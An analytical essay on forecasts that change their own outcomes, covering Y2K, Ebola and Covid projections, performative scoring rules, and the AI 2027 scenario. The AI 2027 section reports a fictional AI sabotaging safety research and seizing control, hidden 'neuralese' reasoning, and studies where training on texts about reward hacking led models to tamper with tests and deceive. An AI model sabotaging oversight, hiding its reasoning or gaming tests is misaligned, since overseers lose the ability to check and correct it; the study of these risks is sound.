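Suppose a coastal town is deciding whether to build a sea wall. The table shows invented costs in millions of pounds, including flood damage, with the regret in brackets.

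| Plan | Sea rises little | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 (0) | 40 (5) | 200 (140) |
| High wall now | 60 (60) | 60 (25) | 60 (0) |
| Low wall, raised later if needed | 25 (25) | 35 (0) | 80 (20) |

The low wall is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but its regret never exceeds £25 million. The other plans could have a regret of £60 million or £140 million. Lempert and colleagues find that robust plans are often adaptive, like the low wall, which means that people can change them as they learn more.

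The town still needs some prediction, but much less than a full forecast. If we leave out the moderate case and let p be the chance that the sea rises little, the low wall has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 36% and 83%. Two experts who put p at 45% and 75% can therefore both recommend the low wall.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They rejected several plans before settling on one that sets environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusts policy every year to meet them, unless the cost becomes too high. It did well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and under four ways of valuing the results. They then tested the plan against surprises they had asked colleagues to invent. They used a simplified model to demonstrate the method and drew no policy recommendations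 from the results.

The method depends on which futures are listed. Lempert and colleagues think that leaving out an important future is a worse mistake than including an impossible one. But they can only include futures that somebody can describe, or that a computer can produce from rules somebody wrote, so opacity remains a problem. If analysts look only at the largest regret, one terrible but almost impossible future can dominate the choice, so someone still has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include.

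### Keeping a forecast sealed

A forecaster can test how good her forecasts are by writing one down and keeping it secret until the outcome is known. She might leave it with a lawyer, or publish a digital fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the text. Nobody can read the forecast from the code, but if she later changes a word, the code will no longer match. She needs to add random characters to the text first, because otherwise a reader could calculate the code for every figure from 0% to 100% and see which matched.

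Since nobody reacts to a sealed forecast, ordinary scoring works again, provided the forecaster doesn't act on the forecast herself in ways that could affect the outcome. Secrecy does little good if other people can run the same model. Her score also shows only how well she forecasts when nobody else sees the forecast, not whether she could have predicted the effect of publishing it.

Sealing also makes it easy to cheat. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone can seal a forecast for each set and later open only the one that is entirely right. To prevent this, forecasters should announce how many forecasts they have sealed and open every one.

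The obvious objection to withholding a forecast is that people can't act on a warning they haven't heard. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a 20% chance of failing this winter, and that a warning would lead its owner to lower the water and cut the chance to 5%. If she seals the forecast to get a fair test of her skill, she leaves the risk 15 percentage points higher than it would have been, which no improvement in her record could justify. She can instead publish the warning and seal a second forecast that the dam will have a 5% chance of failing once the owner has heard it. This tests her estimate of the reaction without withholding the warning, although the result from one dam is very little evidence.

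People may also hear a warning and do nothing. Wack writes that Shell informally told the governments of the main oil-importing countries about the coming disruption. His team concluded from these talks that governments would react only after it had happened. This is one company's impression, and it doesn't justify withholding a warning, since Shell could not have known how governments would respond without telling them.

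The case for withholding a forecast is stronger when publication would bring about the harm. A regulator who fears a run on a solvent bank could start one by saying so. She can keep the forecast from depositors and tell the central bank, which can lend the bank enough to pay them. The forecast is still public in the sense used here, because the central bank has heard it and can affect the outcome, so it isn't a clean test of her skill. Her silence may also reveal her fear, because depositors will guess the reason if she normally publishes a rating for every bank and leaves one out.

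### Choosing a form

The right form depends mainly on how people will react and on what they need to decide.

| Situation | Form to use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publication will barely change the outcome, or the forecaster can find a harmless figure that stays true | A single probability or range | It will be wrong if she misjudges the reaction |
| A few known actions determine most of the outcome | A conditional forecast for each action | Nobody can check the forecasts for actions not taken |
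| The forecaster controls part of the outcome, as a central bank does | A forecast with a stated assumption about her own decisions | Readers may mistake the assumption for a promise |
| Nobody can give sound probabilities, and readers need to imagine unfamiliar futures | Several scenarios with different endings | Readers may treat the most vivid one as a prediction |
| Someone must act now, and experts disagree about the future | A robust plan, with the futures in which it fails | It may miss a future that nobody thought of |
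| The aim is to test the forecaster, and nobody needs the warning | A sealed forecast | Nobody can use it |
| Publication would cause the harm it describes | A forecast shared only with people who can prevent the harm | Outsiders cannot check it, and silence may alarm them |

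## Judging a forecast that may have changed its own outcome

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will probably fail this winter, the owner lowers the water level, and the dam survives. Her warning may have saved the town below, or the dam may have been sound and her warning wrong.

The dam's survival barely helps to decide between these. Suppose it had an 80% chance of failing if she was right and 5% if she was wrong, and that we thought the two equally likely beforehand. If the owner had ignored her and the dam had survived, the chance that she was right would have fallen from 50% to

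0.20/(0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 17%.

But if lowering the water removes nine-tenths of the risk in either case, the dam will probably survive whether or not she was right, and the chance falls only to

0.92/(0.92 + 0.995) ≈ 48%.

To judge the forecast, we have to estimate what would have happened without the warning and find out whether people acted because of it or for some other reason. Similar places where people took few precautions often provide the best evidence, because we can observe what happened there, but they may differ in other ways or benefit from precautions people took elsewhere.

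### The year-2000 problem

Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, forecasters warned that bank systems, lifts and air navigation could fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies checked millions of lines of code and replaced equipment, and very little went wrong. In the first hour of the new year, the worst reported failure in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine with the wrong date.

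In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K had been wasted. He had said in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated, so he was also defending his own forecast. His main evidence was a comparison between those who prepared thoroughly and those who did not.

| Group | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | About A$12 billion, or roughly A$630 per person | No serious failures |
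| Italy | Official committee first met in February 1999; work confined to critical systems | No serious failures |
| Small US businesses (over 23 million) | Many not ready, according to surveys | Few reported failures |

Worldwide spending may have reached US$500 billion. Quiggin gives no spending figures for Italy, so the table compares effort instead, and the difference was large. The head of the Italian committee estimated in 1999 that only 15% of Italians knew what the problem was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year.

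One of several replies in the US government's final report was that small firms don't report problems they fix quickly. Surveys before the new year had found that over 70% of companies had already had date-related faults, and almost all of these faults were unknown to the public. Quiggin responds that if firms could repair faults so easily, most of them could have waited for something to break and then fixed it.

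Another reply was that the countries that did little also relied less on computers. That may be true of very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, since the fault was most common in old programs.

The most serious reply is that Italy benefited from American work. Quiggin doubts this because the warnings had said that people must check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia did not copy Italy. His first point is weaker for software that many countries share, since a manufacturer that corrects a program in California can send the correction to Milan. If Italy did benefit this way, its experience is poor evidence of what would have happened if nobody had acted, but it is still good evidence that one more country could have spent much less, which is what an Australian minister needed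 to know.

Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear before the date arrived. Gartner, a consulting firm, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implies about 1.9 times as many in 2000. Nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. But the absence of failures in 1999 could have been luck. If the expected number had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been between five and six. That many failures would be far from the collapse of society, but they might justify extra work on power stations and hospitals. Quiggin himself makes an exception for a few systems that have to run continuously.

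The warnings almost certainly caused the spending, since few companies would otherwise have searched old programs for two-digit dates. That doesn't show that the spending prevented a disaster. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said in January 2000 that the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done more than they had by early 1998. Italy started late, did little, and had no such disaster. This is strong evidence against his claim, unless other countries' repairs protected Italy. It is much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that some large, old payroll and accounting systems needed repair.

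Some defenders of the Y2K spending point to other benefits. In *Rankin On Thursday*, a column published days after the new year, Rankin (2000) argued that the benefits had exceeded the costs. The Canberra Times reported in *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* that the Australian Treasury had thought the new equipment could raise productivity. If the spending did have these benefits, less of the money was wasted, but that would not make the forecast of widespread failure more accurate.

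Officials had little reason to find out who was right. Quiggin points out that a manager who advised waiting risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything broke, while one who overspent could credit the spending for the lack of trouble. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Quiggin finds in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind 25 years after the event.

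### Ebola in 2014

In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. Both figures assumed no further intervention and no change in people's behavior. The CDC also calculated that the epidemic would be almost over by that date if about 70% of patients were soon in treatment units or other places where they were unlikely to infect anyone.

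By that date, the two countries had reported fewer than 20,000 cases. Multiplying by 2.5, the CDC's allowance for unreported cases, gives fewer than 50,000, or under 4% of the 1.4 million.

This does not refute the projection, because its condition did not hold. Foreign governments sent money and staff, and many Liberians and Sierra Leoneans changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. But we can't credit the whole difference to publication. President Obama announced a military mission to Liberia on 16 September, a week before the CDC published its figures, although officials may have seen them earlier. New cases in Liberia were falling before the Americans had finished most of their treatment units, and American officials later said that the 11 units their military built had treated only 28 Ebola patients. Liberians who had seen neighbours die also had reason to change their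 behaviour whether or not they knew about the projection.

The remaining question is hard to settle because epidemics grow exponentially. In 120 days, an epidemic that doubles every 20 days grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 40 days grows only eightfold. A large gap between the projection and the outcome could therefore come from a moderate change in behaviour or from a moderate error in the growth rate that the forecaster assumed.

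### Imperial College's report of March 2020

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which modelled the course of Covid-19 in Great Britain and the United States. It estimated about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people behaved as usual, a scenario it called unlikely. With moderate measures, such as isolating the sick and protecting older people, it still projected about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain. It recommended much stricter measures to suppress the epidemic.

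*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) examines how the report may have changed the epidemic it described. The first way was through scientific advice. On 9 March, SAGE, the committee of scientists that advised the British government, was still offering ministers a choice of measures. It discussed Imperial's work on 16 March, and two days later it made a single recommendation, to close schools immediately. One graph in the report showed projected demand for intensive care far above the number of beds. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that some SAGE members may not have known how large the gap was until they saw the graph.

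The second way was through policy. The government dropped its earlier strategy at once and adopted almost all the recommended measures within days. White, in *How models change the world*, calls the report pivotal. The timing supports her, but ministers could also see infections rising, so without the report they might still have acted, but a little later.

The report may also have influenced people directly, though Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider this more speculative. In many places, people reduced their contacts before governments told them to, but they may have been responding to news of infections and deaths rather than to the report. The effect matters for forecasting because Imperial's results depended heavily on the assumed effectiveness of social distancing, and its actual effectiveness depends partly on how frightened people are. Under a rule that allows one visitor at a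 time, for example, a person could comply by seeing the same friend all month or a different friend every night.

By March 2022, the United Kingdom had recorded a little over 160,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test. The report's figures, including the 510,000, were conditional forecasts, which van Basshuysen and colleagues call projections. By acting on the report, the government changed which projection applied but did not make any of them false. Critics who call the report wrong because fewer than 510,000 people died overlook that the figure was conditional. We also cannot say that the report saved 350,000 lives, because vaccination began in December 2020 and people would have avoided some infections without any orders.

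It would be fairer to check the projection whose assumptions came closest to what the government did. Van Basshuysen and colleagues also describe a proposal to score the difference between projections with and without a policy, since such a model is meant to estimate what the policy achieves. But this would require estimating the policy's actual effect, which nobody can observe directly.

Sweden comes closer to being a test, because it kept most shops and schools open. In April 2020, researchers there adapted Imperial's approach and projected about 96,000 Swedish deaths by the end of June under the measures then in force. Fewer than 6,000 people had died by then. A change in government policy can't explain the gap, because the policy stayed roughly the same. Many Swedes cut their contacts voluntarily, and the projection seems to have allowed too little for this. That is a reason to think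 fewer than 510,000 people would have died in Great Britain without government orders, though it doesn't show how many would have died if people had carried on as usual.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues think we should judge such models by their effects as well as their accuracy. They compare the modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably have a fatal heart attack within ten years unless he changes his habits. If he changes them and lives, nobody calls her incompetent for being unable to prove that he would have died. But they insist that modellers should not build or choose a model for the effect it will have, a rule they call "no wishful modelling".

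The rule matters because exaggeration can make later warnings less effective. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that when SAGE called for a short lockdown in autumn 2020, ministers may have been less willing to order one because of the belief that Imperial's figures had been too gloomy.

### When a correct forecast is weak evidence

A forecast that comes true after publication can be just as hard to interpret. Kopec's definition of reflexive prediction includes forecasts that change the probability of what they predict. Kopec shows that publishing a forecast can weaken, reverse or strengthen the support that its success gives to the theory behind it.

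He measures support by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the observed result if the theory is true divided by its chance if the theory is false. A ratio above 1 supports the theory, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

In his example, three people, A, B and C, vote for candidate X or candidate Y. An analyst has a theory that A will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, each voter decides by tossing a fair coin. If the theory is true, X has A's vote and loses only if B and C both vote for Y, so X wins with probability 3/4. If the theory is false, X needs the votes of both B and C, and wins with probability 1/4. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 3, so a win for X supports the theory.

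Now suppose the analyst announces her prediction over a loudspeaker, and A responds by tossing her coin first and telling the others the result. If A votes for X, the others toss their coins as before, and X still wins with probability 3/4. If A votes for Y, the others both vote for X, and X is certain to win. The ratio is now 3/4 divided by 1, or 3/4, so each success is evidence against the analyst's theory, even though her prediction comes true more often than before.

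The table adds Kopec's other two cases. Its last column shows how confident someone should be in the theory after X wins, if they started out giving the theory a 50% chance.

| What voters do | Chance X wins if theory true | Chance X wins if theory false | Ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hears the prediction | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X; A and C toss coins | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
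| B and C vote for X if A votes for Y | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43% |
| B and C vote for X if A does | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 80% |

If publication alone settles the outcome, the ratio is 1 and a correct prediction is no evidence. The person who started the rumour about Merton's bank was in this position. Kopec admits that these voters are artificial, but the cases show that we can't correct for publication with a standard discount, because the right correction depends on how people reacted.

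Merton worried that a self-fulfilling prediction hides the forecaster's mistake, and King and Mertens (2023) give a modern example in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*. Some police forces use computer programs that predict which areas will have the most crime. Police send extra patrols to those areas and so record more crime there, which appears to confirm the prediction even if the amount of crime hasn't changed.

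A school experiment from 1968 shows that a prediction with no basis can appear to come true. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable progress, but they had chosen the names, about 20% of the school, at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more on an intelligence test than the others. King and Mertens note that later reviewers warn against overstating the size of such effects. Without the random choice, the researchers could not have detected the effect, because they could not have known that the two groups differed only in what their teachers expected.

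### Why ordinary scoring rewards influence

A forecaster who knows that her forecast will affect the outcome can sometimes improve her Brier score by misreporting. Suppose an event has a 60% chance if she says 60%, and each extra point in her forecast raises its chance by 0.3 points. If she publishes f, the chance becomes

0.3f + (0.7 × 0.6).

The only fixed point is 60%, and her expected Brier score for publishing it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240.

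If she publishes 67.5% instead, the chance rises to 62.25%. Her forecast is now more than five points too high, but her expected score is

(0.675 − 0.6225)² + (0.6225 × 0.3775) ≈ 0.238,

which is better. Like the lie about the advertising campaign, her exaggeration makes the outcome easier to predict, and she gains more from this than she loses in accuracy.

The gain here is only about 0.002, but the temptation grows quickly with her influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derives the forecast that gives the best expected score. If p is the original chance and α is the number of points by which each extra point in the forecast moves it, her best report is

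p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

provided that α is below 0.5 and the result lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, this gives 67.5%. With α = 0.4, it gives 80%, when the actual chance would be 68%. If α reaches 0.5, she does best by announcing that the event is certain, although its chance is then only 80%.

Chan also considers forecasts that push the chance back towards 50%, such as when a confident election forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. The forecaster then does best by sounding less sure than she is. In both models, every proper scoring rule gives her a reason to misreport unless the original chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

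Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes, with reactions chosen at random. On a measure that combines the errors on all five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average. Because the reactions were simple and artificial, this figure shows that large errors are possible, not how common they are among real forecasters.

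Their paper gives the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts a run on a bank. If the newspaper published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the run would then have that probability. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for 10% or 90% and 0.24 for 60%. A system that chose among these forecasts by score would avoid 60%, but the score would give no reason to prefer 10%, which leaves the bank open, to 90%, which probably closes it.

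### Changing how forecasters are paid

Chan's remedy is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount and audit her forecasts, with a larger penalty the further they are from the original chance. Since nothing else affects her pay, she does best by reporting that chance. Adding audits to an ordinary scoring rule helps less. In the example above, an expected penalty equal to the square of her exaggeration would lower her best report from 67.5% to about 62.1%, but no finite penalty would bring it to 60%.

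However, an auditor must have some idea of what an honest forecast would have been. That is possible if an institution has concealed documents showing that it believed something else. It is much harder if an exaggerated forecast looks as plausible as an honest one. Chan also doesn't know how anyone would impose such a penalty on a computer program. Finally, fixed pay gives a forecaster little reason to work hard to find the true chance.

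Oesterheld and colleagues look for a better scoring rule instead. For a yes-or-no question, they can design one that brings the best report as close to a fixed point as they like, if they know the maximum strength of people's reactions. But the rule has to penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and a few cents near 50%, so she would have almost no reason to be careful about an evenly balanced question. They prove that every rule this accurate has the same defect, and that no rule can be this accurate for questions with three or more outcomes. If a question has several fixed points, their rule also gives the forecaster a reason to favour the highest or the lowest.

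They have more success when they change the forecaster's goal. She treats the current chance of the event as given, forecasts that chance, and keeps revising as the electricity company did, rather than choosing the forecast and its effect together. If the revisions settle, they settle at a fixed point. Developers could train a program this way, though the starting point may determine which fixed point it reaches. It is harder to make a human expert ignore her influence when she understands it.

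A prediction market, in which people bet on the outcome, gets a similar result by giving each trader only a small share of the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the market's forecast is then close to a fixed point. This works less well if one trader is rich enough to move the price alone.

Another remedy is to make forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers forecasts of what each possible action would lead to. It argues that several forecasters can give a decision-maker honest advice where a single forecaster would have reason to distort it. In a zero-sum contest, one forecaster gains exactly what the other loses. Steering the decision-maker towards an action with more predictable results improves both forecasters' scores, so neither gains an advantage over the other. The contest needs at least two forecasters who know the subject well, but an unfamiliar danger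 may have only one expert.

### When "it was heeded" is a fair defence

When a forecaster says that what she warned of didn't happen because people heeded the warning, she is making a claim about causes, and others can check much of it. This partly answers critics who object that she could excuse any failed warning this way.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people judging the forecaster can start with what she published. If she said what would happen without action and described the action that would prevent it, as the CDC and Imperial College London both did, a change of course was part of her forecast. If she said only that a disaster was coming, and mentioned that it depended on inaction only after it failed to arrive, she is revising her forecast to fit the result.

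The action people took in response to a forecast must also have been large enough and early enough to explain why the outcome differed from it. Suppose a forecaster warned that a flood would damage 1,000 houses, and it damaged 100. Residents had put sandbags around 150 of the houses that escaped. Even if all 150 would otherwise have flooded, the total without her warning would have been only 250, so her forecast was at least four times too high. This kind of limit is harder to calculate for an epidemic, because preventing one infection may prevent many others.

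People may also have acted for other reasons. If they had begun to act before the forecaster spoke, as the American government had before the CDC published its Ebola figures, she may have been right about the danger without having helped to avert it. Finally, places that ignored the warning should have done worse, unless something specific kept them safe. The year-2000 forecasters had trouble with this test. Saying that other countries repaired the software Italy used is a better explanation than saying Italy was lucky, because investigators can check which programs Italy used and who corrected them.

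These checks often will not settle the matter. Her forecast of what would happen without action should then count as neither a success nor a failure, though any forecast she made of what would happen with action can still be scored. If she has issued ten warnings and says that people heeded eight, we may have only two left to judge how well she foresees danger, which is too few to justify much trust. Those two may also be her weakest, because people are more likely to act on a warning backed by strong evidence, so a record based on them alone could make her look worse than she is.

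## The procedure applied to AI 2027

On 3 April 2025, a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which machines overtake people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* is written as a month-by-month story and includes many figures that anyone could later check. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the AI company OpenAI the year before.

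### The story and its two endings

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has a system that writes software better and faster than its best engineers. By September a successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. China steals an earlier model in February 2027 and stays a few months behind.

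Agent-4 does not have the goals its makers intended. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of questions the company could not tell whether an answer was honest or only looked honest. In September 2027, safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and in October someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of managers and officials then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

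The two endings split at this decision. In the "race" ending, the company continues, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and AI systems gradually take control of governments and the economy before turning on people. In the "slowdown" ending, people remain in control. The authors, who recommend neither ending, wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point.

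The AI 2027 team wrote each period by asking what would happen next. After reaching an ending, they threw the draft away and began again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), the team spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions before the blogger Scott Alexander turned them into a narrative.

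The detail in AI 2027 makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. Co-author Eli Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when a particular one was unlikely. It therefore makes sense to judge the scenario's claims one at a time.

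### Where the story becomes guesswork

AI 2027 says that some parts of its forecast are better founded than others. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 the AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and AI 2027 says this stage could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than in the story. From October 2027, the forecast relies on guesses about the strategies of systems cleverer than people, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

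Popper's argument about new ideas applies to the breakthroughs of March 2027, one of which is "neuralese". Today's AI systems reason by writing text and reading it back, and each word or fragment of a word carries only about 17 bits of information. With neuralese, a system would instead pass thousands of numbers back to itself, and people could not easily read them. AI 2027 could describe this method because researchers at Meta had published a version of it in 2024. It also says that some other invention might do the same job, since it could not describe a method that nobody had thought of.

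That is a sensible way to forecast progress, but the plot depends on which invention arrives. AI 2027 says that if AI systems still reason in readable English in 2027, people would notice bad intentions much more easily and the story would be more hopeful.

Agent-4's goals are harder still to forecast. AI 2027 says that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have, and that it follows one hypothesis to make the story concrete. Someone estimating a risk from the scenario could treat its dates and figures as evidence about trends, but should give the goals a wide range or leave them blank, as with the machines running the electricity grid.

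### The most likely year and the median

Because of its title, many people thought AI 2027 confidently predicted that AI would match people in 2027. Its authors considered that year the most likely one (the mode), but they gave later dates for the median, by which they thought the chance was 50%.

Suppose a forecaster gives the arrival of some technology a 20% chance in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the remaining 43% on later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the technology arrives in some other year or never. The cumulative chance passes 50% during 2030, so the median is 2030.

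A story about the most likely course of events also tends to place events too early, because it leaves out delays that are each unlikely. If ten independent delays each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

In January 2026 the team set out its past estimates in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). These are the authors' median dates for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every intellectual task:

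| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the top of *AI 2027* saying that they did not know when such AI would be built, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. Newspapers including the Guardian and the Independent nevertheless exaggerated the change by comparing 2027 with new medians or with the output of a new model. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

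The newspapers were only partly to blame. The team admits it had not reported its old medians prominently, and the scenario's dates had matched Kokotajlo's median when he started writing. Forecasters who put a year in a title should expect people to remember it rather than the range.

### How much confidence the record justifies

Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. "What 2026 Looks Like" was a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. He correctly predicted that AI systems would improve by reasoning in steps and by using more computing power to answer each question. He also foresaw training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports.

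Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by Alexander, lists some predictions that Kokotajlo got wrong. Two events came earlier than he predicted: the export controls came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and an AI system first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. The rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen.

This is a good record for a detailed five-year forecast, but it is only one forecast. People took an interest in it because it had done well, and nobody had asked other well-informed people in 2021 what they expected, so we can't tell how far Kokotajlo beat them. The post also ended before the stage at which AI speeds up its own development. That stage is the most important part of AI 2027, the sequel he had promised on 2027 and beyond, so his record does not extend to it.

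His more recent forecasts depend on figures that are hard to measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August 2026, the team explains a simple way to predict when a leading company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift is u today, has to reach U, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, the wait in months is

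d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift at about 4, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. A study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029. The date moves by 20 months depending on which estimate of present uplift the forecaster believes, even with U and d unchanged.

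Two other methods, one based on revenue and one on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave nearly the same date as the uplift method. Kokotajlo found this striking and took it as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because he supplied the estimates for all three methods and the team concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

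### Who read it, and what they might do

AI 2027 was a public forecast. Its team reported almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The most powerful known reader was the American vice-president, JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

One worry is that AI 2027 hastens the race it describes. The critic quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that most readers take the scenario as a warning about losing to China, because its plot centers on the contest with a Chinese company. When Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might continue. The critic concludes that the scenario completely failed to make officials take a pause seriously.

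Another reader replied that American officials had seen new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, and that it was an achievement for the vice-president even to treat a pause as conceivable. Both readings fit the interview. Nobody knows what Vance would have said without reading the scenario, so his answer is very weak evidence of its effect in either direction.

*AI 2027* says in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling effect, but that its authors "emphatically are not doing this" and hope the story does not come true. A contributor to Reboot's *The future is constructed, not predicted* asks why this was left in a footnote, and why the scenario does not show readers where people could still change the course of events. The complaint is fair, because publishing a forecast can have an effect that the forecaster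 does not want. For example, a company that reads that its rivals will soon have superhuman AI researchers has a reason to hurry.

The opposite worry is that the forecast will prompt a slowdown and so make itself false. That outcome would presumably be welcome, since the stated aim of AI 2027 was to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures.

AI 2027 could push the outcome both toward its forecast and away from it. A company might speed up because it expects others to, making the forecast more likely to come true, while a government might restrict AI because it expects rapid progress, making the forecast less likely to come true. If responses of the first kind raised the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 by four percentage points and responses of the second kind lowered it by four, the chance would be unchanged, even though publication had altered company budgets, laws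 and perhaps how carefully people built the systems.

### When the readers are machines

AI systems are another audience, because developers train them on large amounts of internet text, including forecasts about AI. AI 2027 describes how this could affect their behaviour. A system that has learned to predict text can imitate many kinds of author, and further training teaches it to write as a helpful assistant. To do so, it draws on what it has read about how AI assistants behave. According to AI 2027, this is why ideas from science fiction seem to turn up in the behaviour of real systems.

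Researchers have begun to test this. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by changing a test so that a faulty program passes. Another set said that Claude never did this. Neither set contained examples of the cheating. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tampered with tests. The later training that turns a model into an assistant removed the most serious of these behaviours, but some smaller effects remained.

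For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text, which makes it easier to tell whether the text caused a change in behaviour. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misbehaviour score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

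These experiments show that predictions about AI can affect how a model behaves, but they do not show that AI 2027 has done so. The researchers used many documents on a single theme, while AI 2027 and the discussion of it make up a tiny share of the text that a leading company trains on. The models in the second experiment were also much smaller than the leading ones, and a model's answers on a test may differ from what it does when it has real tasks and access to real systems.

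If the effect turns out to matter, developers can limit it by leaving such forecasts out of the training text or adding more accounts of AI behaving well, and people can still read the warnings. A wheat economist has no similar option, because the growers who need his forecast are also the people whose reaction makes it wrong.

### A forecast on condition that nobody slows down

AI 2027 is a scenario that branches into two endings only in October 2027, so it gives just one version of 2026. AI 2027 tried to make up for this by offering prizes for rival scenarios.

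Until 2026 the team also left unclear whether its forecast dates allowed for political delays, such as a government stopping a project. The scenario's supplements implied that they did, but in the August 2026 update the team admits that it had not thought much about this and that some of its members had been assuming the opposite. It has now decided that its forecasts describe what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

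That makes them conditional forecasts, so they would not be wrong if governments restricted AI in 2027 and the predicted systems did not arrive. The condition also deals with part of the publication problem, since a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown is not proved wrong if publishing it causes one. It helps less with the race, because if the forecast attracts money that buys more chips, the fastest feasible progress becomes faster.

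It is also hard to say when the condition has failed. A national ban on training would clearly break it, but it is less clear whether a company delaying one model by two weeks would. The team could say how long a delay must be to count.

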